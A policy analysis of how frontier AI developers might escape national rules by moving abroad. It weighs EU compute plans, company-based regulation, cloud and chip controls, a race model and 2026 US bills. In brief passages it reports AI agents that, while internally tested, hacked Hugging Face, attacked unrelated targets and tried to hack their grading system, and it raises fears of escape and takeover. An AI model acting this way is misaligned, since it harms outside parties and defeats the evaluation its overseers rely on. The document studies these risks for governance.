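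Redwood overstates the point slightly. A threat to leave can influence politicians who doubt they could block a departure or do not want to be seen trying. A company can also make a smaller and more credible threat, such as building its next data centre or research office abroad. Leicht's idea of a hedge would strengthen such threats. They would put pressure on a government that wanted the investment, but would not free the company from federal control of its existing models.

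### Whether controls create foreign rivals

The June order also gave other governments a reason to want models that Washington can't switch off. The Commission's spokesman said that emergency measures should not discriminate against partners, and Virkkunen insisted that Europe was "not a security risk", according to The Star's *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'* (2026). In *The suspension of access to Anthropic's frontier AI models* (2026), Renew Europe, the liberal group in the European Parliament, called for faster investment in European computing and AI. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the Parliament, wanted the EU to pool its compute with countries such as Canada, Britain and Singapore.

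Such statements are easy to make after a shock, and the EU's main programme predates the order. *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) describes a package of 3 June that aims for €422 billion ($490 billion) of investment in chips, data centres, cloud services, AI and open-source software over ten years. The Commission has not yet confirmed where the money will come from. Even if it all arrives, it will average about $49 billion a year, roughly what OpenAI alone planned to spend on compute in 2026.

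The package would also triple the EU's data-centre capacity in five to seven years. The world's stock of AI chips roughly tripled in 2025. The two figures measure slightly different things, but Europe could meet its target and still have a smaller share of the world's AI compute than it has now.

Sandra Wachter, an Oxford professor of technology and regulation, thinks Europe should build smaller, more efficient models instead of trying to match American ones. European companies could also run Chinese open models on their own servers. Washington could not switch those models off, but The Decoder warns that Beijing might withhold the next version or change its licence.

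So far the order has changed what European politicians say much more than what their governments can build. If it leads to large new data centres outside American control, a discontented laboratory could move there, and Washington would find it harder to keep it in the United States. On the Commission's own timetable, such data centres are at least five years away.

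## What arbitrage would mean for rules against catastrophic risk

The US government could probably stop an American laboratory from leaving, but that would not protect Americans from a dangerous model that another company trains abroad. For most products, a national ban protects people in that country. If France bans an unsafe heater, French homes become safer even if every other country still sells it. But if a model helps someone release a pathogen, or escapes its developer's control, people in France can die whether or not France has banned the model.

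One permissive country can therefore undo much of what careful countries achieve. Suppose ten countries each host one developer, and good precautions keep each developer's chance of causing a catastrophe at 0.1% a year, or about 1% in total. If one developer then moves to a country with no rules and its chance rises to 2%, the total nearly triples, to about 2.9%. Even if the other nine eliminated their risk, the total would still be 2%.

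### Harm before the first sale

A market-access rule takes effect when a company offers a model to customers, but some catastrophes could happen before then. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that any dangerous properties will probably arise during training, when developers find them hardest to assess.

OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, while the company was still testing them internally. According to Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a swarm of AI agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei, who runs Anthropic, worried in September that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

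In *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, Parekh (2026) reports that Amodei wants developers to assess a model's risks as soon as they start training it or using it internally, because an unreleased model can go wrong or be stolen as easily as a released one.

Internal deployment is also becoming more valuable. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. Code volume is a crude measure of progress, but the increase shows that a developer can gain a lot from a model without selling it. A rule that only delays sales might make the problem worse, since the developer could use the model in the meantime to build a stronger one.

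A government can partly close the gap by making internal safety a condition of selling the company's other models. This doesn't work on a developer that sells nothing in the country, such as a foreign military laboratory or a start-up funded by investors. It also fails if meeting the condition costs the developer more than the market is worth, which was true of the three-month wait before training for Larkfield, the hypothetical developer.

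### A race with one careless entrant

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, sets out a simple model of how competition affects caution. Several teams race to build a very powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of caution between 0 and 1. Caution slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its caution. The team with the highest score wins, and the probability that its AI is safe equals its level of caution. If the AI isn't safe, everyone suffers a disaster.

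A team values a safe win of its own at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe win at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster. If *n* teams draw their capabilities at random between 0 and μ, and nobody knows any team's capability, each team's best level of caution is

*s* = μ / (*n* × *e*), up to a maximum of 1.

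Suppose two developers work in the same country and μ is 2. The formula gives at least 1 for any level of enmity, so both choose full caution and the outcome is certain to be safe. A third developer with the same incentives would lower the best level of caution to two-thirds at maximum enmity.

Suppose the third team sets up in a country without rules and takes no precautions, perhaps because its managers don't believe in the danger. This goes beyond the original model, in which every team weighs the danger in the same way, but the same scoring applies, and the third team causes a disaster whenever it wins.

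| Caution of the two regulated developers | Chance that one of them wins | Chance of a safe outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 21% | 21% |
| 75% | 31% | 23% |
| 50% | 42% | 21% |
| 25% | 54% | 14% |

Full caution is no longer best, even for developers who care only about avoiding disaster, because caution by a developer that loses the race doesn't prevent one. Such developers would choose a caution level of about 73%, or about 55% if each also regarded the other's victory as a disaster.

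These numbers give a government little reason to weaken its rules to keep up. The entrant cuts the chance of a safe outcome from 100% to 21%, and lowering the other two developers' caution raises it by only about two percentage points. Slowing the entrant helps much more. If a chip shortage halved its maximum capability, the chance would double to 42% with the other two still at full caution.

The result depends on how much caution slows a team compared with how much teams differ in capability. If capabilities ranged from 0 to 10, full caution would remain the best choice, and the outcome would be safe 57% of the time. Armstrong and his co-authors also found that teams take more risks when they know more about one another's capabilities.

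Several of the model's assumptions fail for real developers. It assumes a single race with one winner, but companies release a long series of AI systems and can change course after an accident. According to Parekh, OpenAI disclosed in November that it had paused training of its most capable models in September. A developer in fifth place could also cause a catastrophe, so a slow but careless entrant may be more dangerous than the model implies.

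The model also assumes that caution has only disadvantages for a developer. Amodei disputes this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he describes a "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, Anthropic asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He has an obvious interest in this account, and he concedes that commercial pressure to lower standards is very real. His argument also applies only to companies that compete for the same recruits, and a careless entrant in a distant country might not be one of them.

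### Regulating the company

Most frontier-AI laws apply to models trained with more than a set amount of compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead regulate the large companies that build the models. For example, a law might apply to any company that spends more than a certain amount a year on AI research or compute. Governments already regulate banks and insurers this way, because these companies' products change too quickly for regulators to write rules for each one.

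Their main evidence is OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model that improved by using more computing power on each answer. Its smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, but it almost certainly took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, so a training-compute threshold at that level would have missed it.

Measuring training compute is also difficult. Lawmakers would have to decide whether to count failed runs, or the compute that one model uses to generate training data for another. If a covered model discovers a more efficient design, they would also have to decide whether the law covers a small new model that uses it. States could answer these questions differently, and developers could exploit the differences to keep a model just below a threshold without relocating, which would be categorical arbitrage.

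A company-based rule removes most of these opportunities for arbitrage, because moving training elsewhere makes no difference if the law covers the company's work everywhere. Such a rule can also cover internal deployment, the protection of secret training methods and the danger of sabotage by staff.

The remaining ways to escape depend on how a company is structured and funded. A developer could divide its research among companies that each spend less than the threshold, unless the law counts affiliates together, as California's SB 53 does for revenue. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that a June 2026 draft in Congress covered only developers with gross revenue above $50 million. That draft would have missed a laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and no product, so spending is a better trigger than revenue.

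No version of the rule reaches a foreign company with no people, assets or customers in the country. Ball and Ramakrishnan counted five to ten American companies at the frontier, and a law that covered all of them would still not cover DeepSeek.

### Duties on cloud providers

A developer that escapes a government's laws may still need another company's computers. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes four roles for companies that supply compute: protecting models from theft, keeping records of large customers, checking what those customers are doing, and cutting off customers that break the rules. Banks and airlines already do similar work for governments when they verify identities and refuse certain customers.

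Cloud companies could do much of this without reading their customers' data. They can probably tell from bills and basic technical records whether a job is a large training run and how much compute it uses. Without access to the developer's code and data, they can't tell what data it trained on or whether it ran a particular safety test. So a cloud company could reveal an undeclared training run, but couldn't confirm that a declared one was safe.

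Heim and colleagues think the scheme would succeed only if many countries adopted it, because AI work could otherwise move to places with less oversight. Concentrated ownership reduces this problem. Five American companies own most of the world's AI compute, so an American law that covered their foreign data centres would reach most of the available chips.

A developer could still try to hide a run by spreading it over several providers. If it split 10²⁶ operations equally among five, each would see only 2 × 10²⁵, and they would have to pool their records to notice the full run. Training across distant sites is difficult at this scale, but developers are working on it for other reasons. Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to companies that own their chips, such as Google and SpaceX, but a company that reports on itself is a weaker check than an independent supplier.

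### Conditions on chip supply

A government that controls the supply of chips can impose conditions in countries with no AI law. The United States could license exports only to data centres that report large training runs, admit inspectors and turn away developers without safety approval. This would cover internal deployment and developers with no American customers.

The conditions that the United States places on chip exports to the Gulf and South-East Asia have so far concerned who may use the chips, above all whether Chinese companies can. Adding safety duties would give host governments a reason to refuse data-centre tenants that are careless about safety, but it would also make American chips less attractive. In July the United States dropped its licence requirement for favoured Emirati buyers, which suggests that commercial and diplomatic interests could quickly weaken the conditions.

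Buyers can also cheat, as the smuggling of chips into China has shown. In December members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about chips that allegedly reached China through a company called Megaspeed. Hashim and colleagues report that he denied knowing about it. Chips keep working after delivery, whatever the seller later demands, although they fall behind newer ones within a few years.

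China's own chips offer a more lasting way to escape a condition that depends on Nvidia's dominance. Huawei still makes too few chips for many buyers to switch now, but the condition may not work in ten years.

### Clubs and treaties

One country's market may be too small to make a developer accept an expensive rule, but several countries can combine their markets. In 2015 the economist William Nordhaus proposed a climate club whose members would charge a tariff on imports from countries that stayed out. Members of an AI club could allow a model into their markets only if its developer follows the club's safety rules everywhere, including in its own research.

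The three-month wait would cost Larkfield a quarter of its worldwide profit. It would therefore accept the wait only if the club's members together supplied more than a quarter of that profit, and otherwise withdraw from their markets. If the EU's share of profits were close to its share of the market, which Siegmann and Anderljung estimated at about 15%, the EU would need partners to impose such a rule. A club that included the United States would easily be large enough.

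A club could also penalise the host country, for instance by withholding chips from it or taxing its other exports. That would pressure a government that shelters a developer with no foreign sales. But it might set off a trade dispute, and members with close ties to the host would be tempted to make exceptions.

A treaty could include the same penalties. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, members had to restrict trade in those chemicals with countries that had not joined. Staying out meant losing suppliers and customers, and eventually every country joined. An AI treaty could similarly forbid members to supply chips, cloud services or model weights to non-members that do not accept the same rules and inspections.

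The comparison with phasing out ozone-destroying chemicals is only partly encouraging. Manufacturers had substitutes for the chemicals, and a country gained little by continuing to make them. But a country that secretly kept building stronger AI might expect a decisive military or economic advantage. Inspectors would also have to check software and research, which are much easier to hide than a chemical plant.

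China is the non-member that would matter most, because it has leading developers and makes some of its own chips. Amodei wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls, and he welcomes the White House's steps to set up a hotline for reporting incidents. The United States could bargain with the controls, but they could also make Beijing less willing to admit foreign inspectors, since it might see any agreement as a way to preserve America's lead.

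### Open weights and cheaper training

If a developer in a permissive country publishes a model's weights, people everywhere can download them. A strict country can forbid local companies to sell the model, but it can hardly stop individuals from copying the file. Users can also remove many safeguards with further training, which takes far less compute than building the model did. Therefore, only the government of the country where the developer works has a good chance of preventing the release.

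This weakens remedies that rely on compute being scarce, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. A cloud provider might still cut off a customer that uses an open model for an attack, and Heim and colleagues list disabling uncontrollable AI systems as one step providers could take. But a criminal group with its own small cluster wouldn't need a cloud provider.

Falling training costs would weaken the same remedies more slowly. Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year. A model that takes 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train today would need about 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations after four years, and would cost about $1.2 million even if chips became no cheaper. It would fall below the EU's threshold for systemic risk and the higher thresholds in California, New York and Illinois, and a small company could train it on rented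 chips in almost any country. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that automated AI research could speed up this decline.

Their own remedy has the same weakness, because a law that covers only companies with large budgets would miss the small company, just as those compute thresholds would miss its model. But they propose the law for the most advanced systems, which still require enormous spending, so it would at least cover the companies likely to reach a dangerous capability first.

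Controls on compute are therefore better at delaying the spread of a capability than at preventing it. The delay can still help if governments use it to fix vulnerable software or stockpile vaccines. Amodei argues that well-built AI systems will be among the best tools for defending against careless or malicious ones. But the best open models, which are Chinese, are only months behind the American frontier, so there may be little time to prepare.

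### The American proposals of 2026

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. In September Amodei called for a slowdown, and on 30 November he published principles for a law. By then Congress was working on the FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI bills.

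The table compares Amodei's plan, as Parekh summarises it, with the three bills that Hashim and colleagues describe.

| Proposal | Who would examine models | What the government could stop | Treatment of internal models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's November plan | Agencies or licensed outsiders, plus evaluators inside each company | Releases and training runs | Risk assessment from the start of training or internal use |
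| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | Dangerous models | July version covered development as well as deployment |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Any release without prior approval | Approval required only for release |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside each company | Releases, and growth in capabilities that is too fast | Tests before internal deployment |

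The July version of FRONTIER would have let the government suspend a model's development or deployment, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. That version would also have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures. None of the three current bills overrides stronger state laws. Rep. Sara Jacobs describes one of them, the SAFE AI Act, as a floor that states can build on (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). A federal floor would reduce what a Californian developer could gain by moving to Texas, although California could still set stricter rules.

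The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three that deals directly with recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors. It would let CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, limit how quickly a developer's models gain capabilities and require a minimum level of human oversight, so CAISI could in effect forbid fully automated AI research. The bill would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. An incident like the Hugging Face hack could then lead to a claim even though OpenAI had not released the models.

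Amodei's speed limit is a waiting period between finishing a much stronger model and using it to build the next one. He suggests that a law might require perhaps 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has started with a voluntary 14-day wait. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that this wait could grow over time and that the company has also delayed its next model.

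Amodei had considered capping the compute that companies use for capabilities research, but he now prefers to block models that pass a capability threshold without adequate safeguards. This rule suits falling training costs, because a dangerous model would pass the threshold however little compute it took to train. But the rule depends on evaluators getting access to models to test them. Anthropic has begun to give outside evaluators access similar to its employees'. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, argues that the law should require independent monitors at every company. Without such a law, a developer could avoid monitors without moving abroad.

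### Would a strict American rule push work abroad?

The FRONTIER Act gives developers the least reason to move, because it sets no binding federal safety standards. Most of its costs would come from outside verification, which several large developers already support. The power to block a model could be expensive for a company whose model was dangerous, but it would give other developers little reason to move.

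MONITOR's approval requirement would work mainly as a market-access rule. A developer that trained its model in Abu Dhabi would still need approval to release it in the United States, so moving the training would gain it nothing. Giving up American customers would usually cost more than waiting for a decision. The bill's weakness is that a developer can keep its strongest model in-house, in California or anywhere else.

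The SAFE AI Act and Amodei's waiting period would give developers more reason to move, because both restrict the research itself. A company might send a new model's weights to a foreign subsidiary, which could take minutes, and let researchers there use the model during the wait. To prevent this, the law would have to cover a company's affiliates and its work worldwide, and officials could reinforce it with export controls on the weights. A law that covered only research on American soil would be a location rule, and the most safety-critical work would be the easiest to move.

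In public, leading developers now worry less about American companies leaving than about Chinese companies catching up. Amodei calls a complete pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he believes authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He thinks a coordinated slowdown could allow an extra year or two for safety research while the United States keeps its lead, if it maintains export controls. OpenAI's leaders also want shared limits on capability, but Parekh notes that their 30 November essay proposes no waiting period, enforcement or role for government.

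Some critics think these plans are far too weak. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the situation to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where slowing down isn't enough and the driver has to stop. He supposes that recursive self-improvement runs through six more generations of Claude, in which case Anthropic's voluntary waits would total only 84 days. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that Amodei's proposals were received coolly outside Anthropic.

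The disagreement depends partly on how much of the American lead a slowdown would use up. With three model generations a year and a 75-day wait after each, developers would spend more than seven months of the year waiting. They would lose less time than that, since they could continue research with older models. Chinese developers might also slow down, because some of them learn from the outputs of American models. Even so, a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days could use up much of a lead that lasts only months. Häggström's side can answer that a lead is worth little if the leader loses control of its own models. In the race example, too, the winner's caution decides whether the outcome is safe.

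The *Pacing the Frontier* letter deals with displacement most directly because it asks for an international effort from the start. It creates no duty that a company could escape, but it restrains nobody until governments agree on rules. Tools for verifying a slowdown would help most with the countries that American law can't reach.

Congress is unlikely to settle these questions soon. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects the prospects for regulation to change when Democrats take control of both chambers in January, but they may face resistance from the White House. The SAFE AI Act's emergency powers would apply almost immediately, but most of its other measures would start 18 months after it became law. If Congress passed it in mid-2027, those measures would start around the end of 2028. By then, OpenAI's full cluster in Abu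 Dhabi would have been running for almost a year, according to Epoch AI's projection.
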